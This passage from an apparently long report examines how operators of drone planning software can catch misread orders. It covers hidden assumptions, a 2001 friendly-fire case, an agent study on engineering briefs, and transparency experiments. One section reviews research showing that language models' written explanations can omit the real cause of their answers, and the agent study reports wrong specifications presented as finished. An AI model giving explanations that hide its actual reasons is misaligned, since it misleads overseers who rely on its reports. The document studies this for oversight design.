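| 6. Routes stay 500 metres from the village, but cameras may view it. Map is two years old | Default distance | The wrong distance, a limit that should also cover cameras, or an outdated outline |
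| 7. Four aircraft patrol the whole stretch, passing each point every 20 minutes | Interpreted from "watch" | The wrong play, if the commander wanted a constant view of the crossing points |
| 8. In a strong headwind, the last aircraft leaves early and flies round the village | Default priority | A commander who would rather keep watching until 0600 |

Line 5 lists what the aircraft will ignore, because "cars and trucks" alone might not make anyone think of barges. The preview has no line for the commander's purpose because this planner has no setting for it. A line such as "Purpose: give warning of supplies" would repeat the commander's words, and it might lead the operator to expect a report about trucks that stop and unload, when line 5 shows that there won't be one.

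The operator should be able to edit each line in place. Suppose the commander meant UTC and also wants to know about boats. Changing line 5 may not affect the routes, but changing line 2 keeps the aircraft out for another three hours, which alters the refuelling times and perhaps the number of aircraft that can patrol at once. The software should then replan and mark every changed line, including those the operator didn't edit.

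## Assumptions the machine cannot state

The preview of the river order includes a warning that the software assumed local time. This warning is possible because the software has a time zone field, found it empty and recorded that it had filled in a value. Most of the conditions a plan depends on have no such field. The river patrol also depends on the aircraft's clocks being right, the cameras being able to tell a truck from a tractor in the dark, and the map showing the river in the right place.

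Nobody can list all of these conditions, because there is no end to the things that could stop an action from working. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. Listing "the map is accurate" raises further conditions, such as whether the map and the aircraft use the same coordinate grid. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) notes that it is hard to capture and validate all the assumptions behind even a single algorithm.

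Software can also report an assumption only if the software can represent an alternative. For example, a planner that treats every time as local cannot report that it picked local time over UTC, because it has no way to represent UTC. The river order contains four kinds of fault.

| Kind of assumption | Fault in the river order | How the software treats it | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
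| Recorded guess | The software fills in local time, but the commander meant UTC | As a choice it made | A question, or a labelled line on the preview |
| Hidden default | A preset lost-link route takes Aircraft 3 over the village | As part of the equipment | Reading the settings stored on each aircraft |
| Shared false data | The village has spread half a kilometre since the map was made | As a fact | A recent photograph, or someone who has been there |
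| Missing concept | Trucks unload short of the bridge, and people carry the supplies south on foot | It has categories for trucks and people, but none for supplies | Someone who knows why the commander gave the order |

Only the recorded guess appears on the screen without extra work. The river preview also shows the lost-link route and the map's age because its designer thought to fetch the route from the aircraft and to include the age. Designers can add other assumptions, but only those somebody has thought of.

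Missing concepts are the hardest for the machine itself to detect. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a robot can recognise the objects in an instruction without knowing which ones the instructor meant. Aircraft that identify every truck correctly may still miss the supplies. Corrections from the operator may not help much. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) explains that robots have trouble telling whether their own picture of a task is inadequate or the person's input is noisy. If the operator keeps turning a camera from the road to a footpath, software with no concept of supplies could easily treat this as inconsistency.

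### A faithful read-back of the wrong place

On 5 December 2001, US Special Forces soldiers were fighting alongside Hamid Karzai's militia at Showali Kowt, a village north of Kandahar, Afghanistan. Taliban fighters still held ground across the river, and the Americans called for air strikes. Loeb (2002) described what happened next in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, based on a senior defence official's account.

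An Air Force controller on the ground used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the Taliban position for a Navy F/A-18, in degrees, minutes and seconds. A B-52 then approached, and its crew needed the position in decimal degrees, so the controller calculated it again and recorded it. Then the receiver's battery died. With a new battery, the receiver started up showing its own position. The controller didn't know it did this and read that position to the B-52's crew, who dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on it.

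The bomb killed three American soldiers. Flying glass cut Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader later that day. *Defense Department Report, December 5* gave the number of Afghan dead as five, but local commanders and Karzai's brother put it at about 25, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*.

Loeb relied on one unnamed official, and the military had not yet released its investigation. However, anonymous officials also blamed the battery change in interviews with the Los Angeles Times. *Ground-Aided Precision Strike* (Theisen, 2003), a paper by a US Air Force bomber pilot, gives the same cause and adds that the B-52 crew entered the coordinates correctly.

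The day after the bombing, before anyone knew the cause, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld listed some possibilities (CNN, 2001). The coordinates could have been wrong to begin with, someone could have sent, received or entered them incorrectly, or the weapon could have had a bent pin. A read-back from the weapon can expose a mistake in sending, receiving or entering coordinates, but these coordinates were apparently wrong to begin with.

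Crews at the time had to read coordinates back only if the controller asked. It is unclear whether this crew read them back, but doing so would probably have made no difference, because the controller would have checked them against the receiver's display and found a match. A hidden default had produced the coordinates, and everyone who handled them afterwards treated them as fact. The Air Force later made the read-back mandatory and told crews to report the coordinates they had entered in the weapon, which was a sensible precaution against other errors.

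The controller did have figures that could have exposed this one, including the position sent to the F/A-18 minutes earlier. But the two formats are hard to compare at a glance. For example, 31°45′36″ and 31.76° are the same latitude. The wrong number would also have looked plausible, because places two kilometres apart differ in latitude by less than 0.02 degrees.

Theisen wanted equipment that would send coordinates directly from the controller to the aircraft, to prevent typing errors. This alone would not have caught the error, because it would have sent the same wrong position, only faster. Theisen also wanted the aircraft's map to show both the target and the controller. That would have let the crew catch the error, because they would have seen the two marks in the same place.

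The river patrol could fail in a similar way. Suppose the operator moves Aircraft 3's lost-link route away from the village before take-off. If the autopilot restarts during refuelling and reloads the preset route, the preview the operator approved will no longer be true.

People can also share a false belief about what their equipment can do. In June 2014, a strike by a B-1B bomber in Afghanistan killed five American soldiers and an Afghan soldier. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the ground controller and the crew both wrongly believed they could detect infrared strobes, the flashing markers that friendly troops wear. The official investigation, quoted in FEDweek's *Poor Communication, Execution Led to 'Friendly Fire' Incident*, found that the strike could have been avoided if the team had understood its system's capabilities, followed standard procedures and communicated effectively.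 If a crew can't detect strobes, a report that it sees none is not evidence that friendly troops are absent, but it will seem to be evidence to anyone who shares the crew's mistake.

### Fifty engineering briefs

A machine might at least label its guesses, so that people could check only those. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, tested this idea on engineering design. Their language agents read a written brief for a part, such as a motor mount, and turned it into a formal specification of the part's material, supports, loads and the regions that had to stay solid or empty. A solver then worked out where to put a limited amount of material to make the part as stiff as possible.

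Of the 50 briefs, 40 stated everything needed, seven left out something important and three described impossible problems that the agent should refuse. The main agent used GPT-6.1-Sol.

| What the agent could do | Right outcomes | Wrong specifications delivered as finished | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the specification from the text alone | 37 | 1 | none allowed |
| Use tools to build, check and draw it, guessing any missing facts | 44 | 6 | none allowed |
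| Do the same, and tag the source of each value | 42 | 8 | none allowed |
| Use the tools and ask questions | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Use the tools and tags, and ask only about values tagged "assumed" | 47 | 3 | 6 |

The tools roughly halved the failures but made the remaining ones harder to spot. Without the tools, 12 of the 13 failures were malformed specifications or refusals, which nobody would mistake for a finished job, while all six failures with the tools looked finished. This was partly because the agent with tools was also instructed to assume missing facts instead of refusing. Just reporting format errors to the text-only agent and letting it try again raised right outcomes to 42 and wrong deliveries to four.

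All six wrong specifications passed the system's 13 automatic checks. Five contained a guess about a missing fact, and one added solid supports that nobody had requested. One of the resulting designs had effectively nothing to carry the intended load. Yang and Wang also planted faults in correct specifications. The checks caught 145 of 148 faults of the types they were built to find, but only 21 of 226 that made the specification differ from what the engineer wanted, such as a reversed force, which is still a valid force.

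Letting the agent ask questions fixed all six misreadings. But 45 of its 59 questions were about 26 briefs that already stated everything. Most of those 45 were probably needless, though one of the six misreadings involved such a brief. The answers came from a script that held the reference solution and could supply missing facts when none of the agent's options was right. Real engineers would be less reliable, so 50 out of 50 is an upper limit.

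The agent tagged every item, and each of the eight wrong specifications had a wrong item tagged "assumed". However, 25 of the 39 correct specifications also had an item tagged "assumed", even with material properties excluded. A wrong specification was therefore about 1.6 times as likely as a correct one to contain such a tag. An engineer using the tags to find all eight wrong specifications would have had to review 33 of the 47, but could have skipped the other 14, which were all correct.

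When the agent could ask only about values tagged "assumed", it asked no questions about the 40 complete briefs, but it got three fewer outcomes right. In each of those three cases, it had tagged the faulty item as an assumption, then acted on its guess without asking.

A second agent, using Claude Opus 5.5, made one mistake that the tags could not reveal. It entered a stiffness of 210,000, which would have been correct for forces in newtons, but the specification used kilonewtons. This made the material a thousand times too stiff. The agent had tagged the value "stated", so an engineer who reviewed only the assumptions would have skipped it.

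These numbers are small, and Yang and Wang built the briefs and judged the disputed answers themselves, disagreeing with each other on eight of 41. The broad pattern is still plausible for drone planning, where better tools could also turn obvious failures into convincing plans for the wrong stretch of river.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A control station might also use a language model to explain its choices. The explanation can be false even if every value on the screen is accurate.

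*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint about the answer in a model's prompt. Models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. Other research in the review found "performative" reasoning, in which the model kept writing out reasoning long after it had settled on an answer. But there is also evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, although the test used only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

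For the river order, this suggests trusting some explanations more than others. Scheduling four aircraft takes several steps, so a model that does it in writing probably depends on what it writes. Choosing between the upstream stretch and the north bank takes one step, so the model could easily choose first and produce a reason afterwards. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, because reasoning can appear faithful while leaving out a factor that mattered. For example, an explanation may correctly mention the headwind but omit the default that determined the route.

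*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that a robot can also do the right thing for the wrong reasons. Suppose a route bends west to avoid a temporary no-fly zone beside the village, but the preview lists the village as the reason. The operator approves the route, which is correct. When the no-fly zone expires at 0300, the next aircraft flies over the village.

Researchers can test a model's stated reason by altering it or the factor it cites. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes an older method, in which researchers insert a mistake into the model's reasoning. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes a test better suited to plans, in which researchers change the factor the model called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes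 as the explanation implies.

An operator could test the explanation by moving the village a kilometre east in a simulator. If the route stays where it was, the explanation was wrong. If the route moves, the village does affect it, but something the explanation omits may affect it too. For routes, it is simpler not to ask a language model for reasons. A conventional planner can record which limit forced the bend, and the preview can display that record.

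### Ways to find hidden assumptions

**Mandatory fields.** The receiver at Showali Kowt would have been safer if it had started up with an empty target field, because the controller would then have had to enter the target again. Loeb's official called for better training, but training relies on someone remembering a quirk of the equipment in the middle of a battle. A drone station could refuse to launch until the operator had supplied a time zone and a distance from the village, but mandatory fields, like compulsory questions, cover only the settings a designer has thought of. Yang and Wang suggest requiring an answer for every important value tagged "assumed". They have not tested this, and it could have interrupted about 70% of the finished jobs in their trial.

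**Tracing each value to the order.** Yang and Wang tried a simpler check on their saved results. A program flagged any specification containing a position or force that it couldn't find in the brief or derive from the brief's numbers by simple arithmetic. It flagged 12 of 32 wrong specifications and 11 of 332 right ones, so a wrong one was about 11 times as likely to be flagged. The flags were far more informative than the agent's own tags, but the researchers devised the check after the runs, and some of the 12 flags fell on correct values. Many of the 20 wrong specifications it missed probably misused numbers from the brief. On the river order, the check would flag "500 metres", which the commander never mentioned, but not "0600 local".

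**Independent interpretations.** Several programs could interpret the same order, and the station could alert the operator wherever their interpretations differ. Running one model repeatedly is a weaker check. In four of Yang and Wang's runs without questions, GPT-6.1-Sol got the same six briefs wrong every time. Its wrong guesses sometimes differed, and comparing the runs would have exposed only those errors.

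Using different models looks more promising. When they could ask only about tagged assumptions, the GPT and Claude agents each got three briefs wrong, but they had only one of those briefs in common. Comparing their specifications would have revealed a difference on the other four. It would also have raised false alarms, because 14 of the 50 briefs had more than one acceptable reading. If every program uses the same old map, comparing them won't reveal that the village boundary is out of date.

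Before approving a plan, an operator could ask the machine what would make it fail. *Can you do this?* (2020) presents a small humanoid robot that answers questions about its abilities and its chance of success before, during and after a task. Its developers had not yet added the simulations it would need to answer hypothetical questions. A drone planner with a good simulator could report that the river patrol fails if the headwind exceeds a certain speed or one aircraft has to leave early.

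It could not report that the commander cares about supplies, because no simulated run would count as a failure if supplies got through. A language model might suggest "the map could be out of date", but that could be true of any mission, and a long list of generic risks would be easy to ignore. The operator should therefore answer the question as well. Someone who imagines the supplies getting through despite a perfect patrol may think of people carrying them on foot.

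Some false assumptions become visible once the aircraft are flying. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) developed a method in which a robot continually compares what it observes with what its model predicted. When a quick statistical test finds a surprising difference, the robot reassesses how likely it is to complete the task. They demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery.

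On the river, the method could detect that an aircraft is burning fuel too fast. It could also detect houses where the map shows fields, if the software predicts what the ground should look like. But it compares the world with the machine's expectations, so it can't detect a difference between those expectations and the commander's. If the aircraft return at 0600 local time, as the machine predicted, the method detects no problem, even though the commander loses three hours of coverage.

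**Tracking a list of assumptions.** A robot can also run yes-or-no tests of the conditions it depends on, an approach known as assumption-alignment tracking. One test might check that the GPS position matches the camera image, and another that each stored lost-link route still avoids the village. The second would catch a route that reverted to its preset during refuelling. Such tests are worth writing for the few conditions whose failure could cause serious harm, but *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* objects that the full list for a sophisticated system is too long to write. It proposes using a model of the robot's decisions to analyse the combined consequences of the assumptions holding or failing, without testing each one. This needs no complete list, but the analysis depends on the model.

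The tests also rest on assumptions. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robots' behaviour, notes that an explicit criterion is valid only where its physical assumptions and its estimates of the robot's situation fit the task. If a test that each aircraft stays 500 metres from the village measures from the outline on the old map, it can pass even when an aircraft is closer than that to the village's present edge.

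## What the transparency experiments found

A plan preview can add the machine's reasons, predictions or uncertainty to the bare plan, which gives the operator more to check but also more to read. Psychologists have tested such additions for over a decade, usually by giving people an automated adviser that is sometimes wrong and varying how much of its reasoning they can see. Many of these experiments measure correct acceptances, the share of good proposals that people approve, and correct rejections, the share of bad ones they refuse. Correct rejections are the closest measure to a catch rate.

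### Choosing between two plans

In an experiment reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles through a simplified version of IMPACT, the US Air Force's prototype control station. For each mission, the software proposed two plans and recommended Plan A, which was sometimes the worse one. Participants compared the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities. They also received four messages, such as patrol reports or news from the commander, only two of which were relevant.

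One display gave the plan alone, another added the agent's reasons, and the fullest also stated its uncertainty. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review from Australia's defence research agency, reports the results:

| Display | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
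| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

When shown the plan alone, participants rejected bad recommendations only slightly more than half the time. Adding the agent's reasons helped them accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding information about uncertainty hardly changed how often they accepted good plans, but it raised correct rejections by another 14 percentage points. Decision time and self-reported workload were about the same with all three displays. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone.

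The uncertainty statements included a cause, as in "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." A reader can then ask whether speed matters for the mission and whether the other plan depends on it less. The result supports the river preview's line about the time zone, which also gives the cause of the doubt.

Stowers and colleagues tested a display that matched that line even more closely. It showed what the agent didn't know and what it had assumed instead, for example that a search would find a missing man quickly. Correct acceptances were highest with this display, but Bhaskara notes that the published account gave no significance tests for them, and it didn't report correct rejections. Participants also rated this version the least usable. These results give designers little evidence that labelling assumptions on a preview helps people catch errors, and some reason to expect that users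 will complain about the labels.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, summarised the IMPACT experiments and research on a robot that accompanies infantry. They wrote that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. The results for the infantry robot were less consistent than this summary suggests.

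### Watching a robot in the squad

The robot, the Autonomous Squad Member, was a simulated ground vehicle. Participants monitored it on a display but didn't approve its plans, so these experiments measured their understanding rather than whether they accepted or rejected plans.

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students into three groups. The first saw the robot's current status, the second also saw the hazardous or helpful ground that influenced its decisions, and the third saw all of this plus predictions and uncertainty. The groups did about equally well on questions about the robot's activities, and their workload didn't differ significantly. Trust rose over the session only in the second group. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

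A later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, also in Bhaskara's review, separated the effect of showing predictions from that of showing uncertainty. Participants who saw predictions understood the robot's reasoning and anticipated what would happen better than those who saw reasons alone. Participants who also saw uncertainty had scores that didn't differ significantly from those of any other group. Trust followed the same pattern, and self-reported workload didn't change.

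The way uncertainty was displayed may explain why showing it helped in one experiment and not in the other. Selkowitz and colleagues used half-transparent blocks and blurred areas. A solid block beside a faded one meant that the robot would use few resources but might use a moderate amount. Mercado and colleagues also used faded symbols, but added a sentence explaining the cause of the uncertainty. The tasks also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

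### When an extra detail brought complacency back

In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) studied people who accept an agent's advice without checking it properly. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while watching for threats and handling messages from command. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of them wrong. One version of the display gave only the recommendation. Another added a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and the fullest also showed how long ago the agent had received that information.

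In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Those who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted the fewest bad ones. When the display also showed the report's age, people accepted more bad recommendations, and not significantly fewer than people who saw no reason. Trust did not differ significantly overall, but it was highest in the group that saw the report's age and lowest in the group that performed best, so choosing the most trusted display would have meant choosing the wrong one.

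The report's age was accurate, but participants couldn't tell from it whether fog reported an hour ago had cleared. Line 6 of the river preview, "Map is two years old", has the same weakness, since the operator can't tell what to conclude from it. "Village may have grown; compare with a recent photograph" would give the operator something to do.

The second experiment gave participants information about both routes. Whichever display they had, they rejected RoboLeader's recommendations more often than in the first experiment, and the agent's reasons made little difference to complacency. Seeing the report's age still appeared to encourage complacency, and participants who saw it decided faster. These results suggest that explanations matter most to operators who know little about the situation. If the river operator can watch live video of the village, another line about the planner's reasoning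 may add little.

Too much information also seems to have hurt performance in an earlier route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues. When a robot joined the team, participants who saw the agent's reasons used less fuel than those with only the basic display. Participants who also saw predictions used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons. Both fuller displays made participants spend longer at each checkpoint than the basic display did.

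### Two vehicles and a recommender

The University of Western Australia ran the largest group of related experiments with Australia's defence research agency. Participants choose one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores are better. Weights show how much each score matters on that mission. Symbols on the map mark factors such as rain, and participants must adjust a vehicle's score if a symbol lies on its path. An automated Recommender does the same calculation and names one vehicle as Plan A.

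The Recommender makes mistakes by overlooking a factor or by adding or subtracting the wrong amount. The basic display shows only how heavily it weighs each score. The fuller display adds a bar chart of the Recommender's adjusted scores, with a symbol for every factor it considered and the amount it added or subtracted. Anyone who compares the chart with the map can find the error by looking for a missing symbol or a number that doesn't match.

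*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared this fuller display with an intermediate one that showed the final scores but not how the Recommender reached them. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) and the two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) compared the fuller display with the basic one. Each cell of the table gives the change from the less detailed display to the fuller one.

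| Experiment | Participants | Recommender right | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 193 | 65% or 90% | 88% to 94% | No significant change | 18.0 to 13.5 s |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 131 | 75% | 86% to 91% | 72% to 73% | 11.7 to 10.7 s |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first | 73 | 80% | 88% to 92% | No significant change | No significant change |
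| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second | 88 | 80% | Higher | No significant change | Faster |

Gegoff and colleagues tested acceptances more strictly by also requiring participants to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The fuller display lowered self-reported workload in both the 2023 and 2024 experiments but raised trust only in 2024.

The fuller display showed the errors, but people still didn't reject significantly more of them. Per 100 missions in the 2024 experiment, participants with the basic display wrongly rejected about 10 good recommendations and accepted 7 bad ones. With the fuller display, they rejected about 7 good ones and accepted about 7 bad ones. Nearly all of the improvement came from rejecting fewer good recommendations.

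This is easy to miss because the researchers' main measure of accuracy combines both kinds of decision. It comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell good advice from bad from how readily they agree:

sensitivity = z(correct acceptances) − z(wrong acceptances)

tendency to agree = ½ × [z(correct acceptances) + z(wrong acceptances)]

Wrong acceptances are the share of bad recommendations that people accept. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the 2024 experiment, the fuller display raised average sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.15, an improvement in judgement, but it also raised the tendency to agree from 0.25 to 0.39. The formulas imply that correct rejections would have risen by about 5 percentage points instead of 1 if that tendency had stayed the same.

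Before the Recommender appeared, the same participants chose the better vehicle in about 83% of practice missions. When it later gave them a bad recommendation, they chose the better vehicle only 72–73% of the time. A bad recommendation may therefore lead to worse choices than no recommendation, although the missions weren't the same and may have differed in difficulty.

In terms of the earlier break-even rule, the fuller display reduced the burden of confirmation more than it raised the catch rate. If the software misreads 50 of every 1,000 river orders and operators behave like the students in the 2024 experiment, the fuller display would cut needless rejections from about 133 to 86. Operators would catch about 36 of the 50 misreadings with either display. Avoiding those 47 needless rejections is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the operation much safer.

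### Less checking

Faster decisions could mean that the display made checking easier or that people checked less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2021), Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues gave participants a calculator for verifying the advice, with a small penalty for using it. More transparency made participants verify less, but it did not improve their accuracy or change their workload. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time. That is reasonable if accuracy doesn't fall, but less checking is a problem for a confirmation step, which is meant to make somebody check.

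Raising the stakes worked better. When a wrong choice would cost more money, participants verified more often and rejected more of the bad advice, though they reported higher workload. But the first of Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 experiments also varied the stakes and found no effect on accuracy, so telling operators that a decision is important may not be enough.

In at least one of the Australian experiments, performance was worse with more transparency. Bhaskara and colleagues found fewer correct rejections and lower sensitivity in 2021, according to Tatasciore and colleagues.

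The Recommender's track record may also affect how closely people check its recommendations. With the fuller display, Gegoff and colleagues' participants rejected 76% of bad recommendations when the Recommender was right 65% of the time, but only 65% when it was right 90% of the time. The intermediate display showed no significant drop. However, the effect of reliability didn't differ significantly between the two displays, so the fuller display may not have caused the drop. A planner good enough for military use should be right more than 90% of the time, and none of these experiments shows how people would check it.

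### Confidence labels, optional detail and no recommendation

Researchers have tried several ways to help people use the extra information better. In the 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues showed half the participants a label saying whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The Recommender was right 90% of the time when the label was "highly" and 60% when it was "somewhat". Participants who saw the labels rejected 74% of the bad lower-confidence recommendations and 64% of the bad high-confidence ones. But the two groups were equally accurate overall, because the labels made people more suspicious on some missions and less suspicious on others.

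This tradeoff is a poor one for plan previews, because operators need them most when the software has confidently misread an order. A "highly confident" label would make operators less likely to notice the misreading.

In Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 experiments, participants could also choose to switch to the fuller display on each mission without penalty. They did so on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and 16% and 24% of participants never did. Their accuracy was no better than when the researchers chose the display for them. In the first experiment, they requested the fuller display more often for missions they expected to be difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would have worse consequences. People would probably click a "show details" button on the river preview when the mission looked complicated, but they might not click it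 for an order with the wrong time zone, which can look simple.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues removed the recommendation for some participants, who had to decide from the information alone. These participants seemed to examine the information more closely, but their decisions were slower and less accurate. The extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) tested feedback meant to help people match their trust to the machine's abilities. More transparency improved accuracy, but the feedback didn't.

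### Ship navigators

Nearly all the participants above were students, but in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 nautical navigators. In 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, the navigators interpreted the output of a system that steers ships away from collisions and shallow water. Four versions of the display gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

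Greater transparency improved the navigators' awareness of the situation without increasing their mental workload. It also helped them understand the system's reasoning as well in heavy traffic as in light traffic. But they took longer to work out the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise caution where time is short.

The extra time is consistent with the faster decisions in Australia, because the navigators had to understand what the system was doing, whereas the students could stop looking as soon as they had picked a vehicle. For the river order, better understanding would be worth a few more seconds of reading before take-off. Those seconds would matter more if trucks were already approaching the bridge.

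*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results from a similar system. Additional information didn't improve every level of awareness, and participants tended to make passive decisions. They preferred displays that helped them anticipate what would happen next. Like trust in the convoy experiment, this preference is weak evidence that the displays help people intervene.

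### What the reviews support

Reviewers disagree about how strong the overall evidence is. Bhaskara examined five early studies in 2017 and concluded that giving an agent's reasons often improved performance, but that adding more information didn't reliably improve it further. A later review by van de Merwe and colleagues was more positive. Its results, as quoted in van de Merwe (2023), pointed to "a promising effect" on performance without added workload when people respond to a machine's proposals or supervise it. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes a review of 17 articles.

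Rajabiyazdi, who studied automation transparency at the University of Toronto, thought narrative reviews were inadequate and combined ten studies in a meta-analysis. The results were not enough to conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. They also don't show that it has no effect, because combining ten studies with varied displays and tasks can leave the average effect very uncertain.

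In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments, including the two whose results had disappointed them. On average, the fuller display increased correct acceptances, sensitivity, trust and perceived usability. It also made people faster, lowered their perceived workload and made them more inclined to agree. It did not significantly change correct rejections. This is good evidence about how that display affects a choice between two vehicles, but six versions of one task from one research group can't show that the result holds elsewhere.

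The best-supported finding is that a well-designed display of reasons helps people accept good advice, usually without making them feel busier. The evidence that it helps them reject bad advice is much weaker and rests mainly on the experiments by Mercado and Wright. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) adds another favourable case. Participants used mission-planning software, and some could see the information about the surroundings that it used to generate routes. This made them less prone to over-rely on the software and improved the team's final performance when the software was unreliable. It also increased their workload, unlike in most of the other experiments. Letting participants interact more with the suggested solution was less successful. When the software was fully reliable, they trusted it less, worked harder and had a poorer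 shared understanding of the situation.

In these favourable cases, the displays may have helped because they gave people a fact about the outside world to think about, such as fog, instead of only showing the machine's calculations. The fuller display in Australia required participants to compare a chart with a map, symbol by symbol, to find an error. Checking a calculation is tedious, and a neat chart may lead people to assume that someone has already done it. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the report's age in Wright's experiment is a partial counterexample, because it was also a fact about the outside world.

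### Why the results conflict

Researchers use the same labels for different displays. "High transparency" meant stated uncertainty in Mercado's experiment, the age of a report in Wright's, and a chart of calculations in an Australian experiment. An average across these experiments combines the effects of different kinds of information, so it is not a very good guide to the effect of any one display.

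Display format probably explains some of the differences in speed. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their participants decided faster because the display used icons and charts, while many earlier displays relied on text. If so, the map and timeline on the river preview should also save the operator time.

Time pressure and other duties may matter more than the display. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether a more transparent aid could offset the harm from time pressure. According to the 2025 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency doesn't appear to offset the effects of high time pressure or competing tasks. A commander handling three radio calls can't count on a better preview to make up for the interruptions.

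Workload findings depend on what researchers ask and when. Most of these experiments used questionnaires, some after every mission and others only at the end of a block. People may report low workload because a display made checking easy or because they stopped checking, and a questionnaire can't show which. Wright also recorded participants' eye movements, which can at least show where they looked. Gegoff and colleagues recommend eye tracking for future experiments.

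Students may also need practice before extra information helps them. In the second of the 2025 experiments, the fuller display had no advantage in the first block of 50 missions. By the last block, participants who had it were more accurate and faster than those with the basic display. Professionals might benefit more than these students because they understand the job, or their habits might lead them to ignore the new display. The results from the 34 navigators offer some support for the first possibility, but that experiment measured understanding, not how often the navigators rejected a bad plan.

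### Worse plans and misread orders

In most of these experiments, people had to decide whether a machine had picked the better of two options. They hadn't given the machine an order to misinterpret. The Australian task displayed a mission statement only for realism, and participants could choose the right vehicle without reading it. The closest equivalent on the river would be a planner that covers the correct stretch but underestimates the headwind.

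Mercado and colleagues' participants came closer to checking a plan against an order, because they had to consider the commander's intent as well as the vehicles' abilities. Their 81% is probably the most relevant figure for a plan preview. But they were following someone else's intent, and the agent's errors were poor choices between plans, so even this figure doesn't measure how often people catch misread orders.

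The true rate could be higher or lower. A commander worried about barges can object to "Do not report boats" without doing any arithmetic, whereas the students had to adjust several scores to find an error. But the students' display contained visible inconsistencies, and a plan to watch the north bank can have none, with sensible routes, accurate predictions and good reasons for every turn. More reasoning would make such a plan look better without revealing that it covers the wrong stretch of river. The line on the preview that shows which stretch the aircraft will watch may therefore be more useful than all the explanation below it.

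## How well operators catch errors in proposed plans

An operator who reads the river preview has to notice what is wrong with a plan that looks competent. People tend to check what a plan contains and overlook what it leaves out, such as barges. The proposal also becomes the starting point for the operator's thinking. Someone who sees a patrol along the north bank may ask whether it covers enough of the bank before asking whether the bank is the right place. Because most plans are correct, the operator seldom finds an error, and approving plans becomes a habit.

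Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine's suggestion instead of looking for and weighing evidence. An experiment with airline pilots found that people can accept a bad suggestion even when they work hard on the problem.

### A route between two storms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a computer that helped them reroute flights around bad weather. Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, altitudes and arrival time. Another ten could also ask it for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as each problem began.

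One problem involved a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The computer's first suggestion passed between two severe storms that might have merged, because the software treated the weather forecast as certain. The computer automatically showed this route to ten pilots, and four chose it. Three of the ten who could ask for a route also chose it, and one of the ten who drew their own routes ended up with it.

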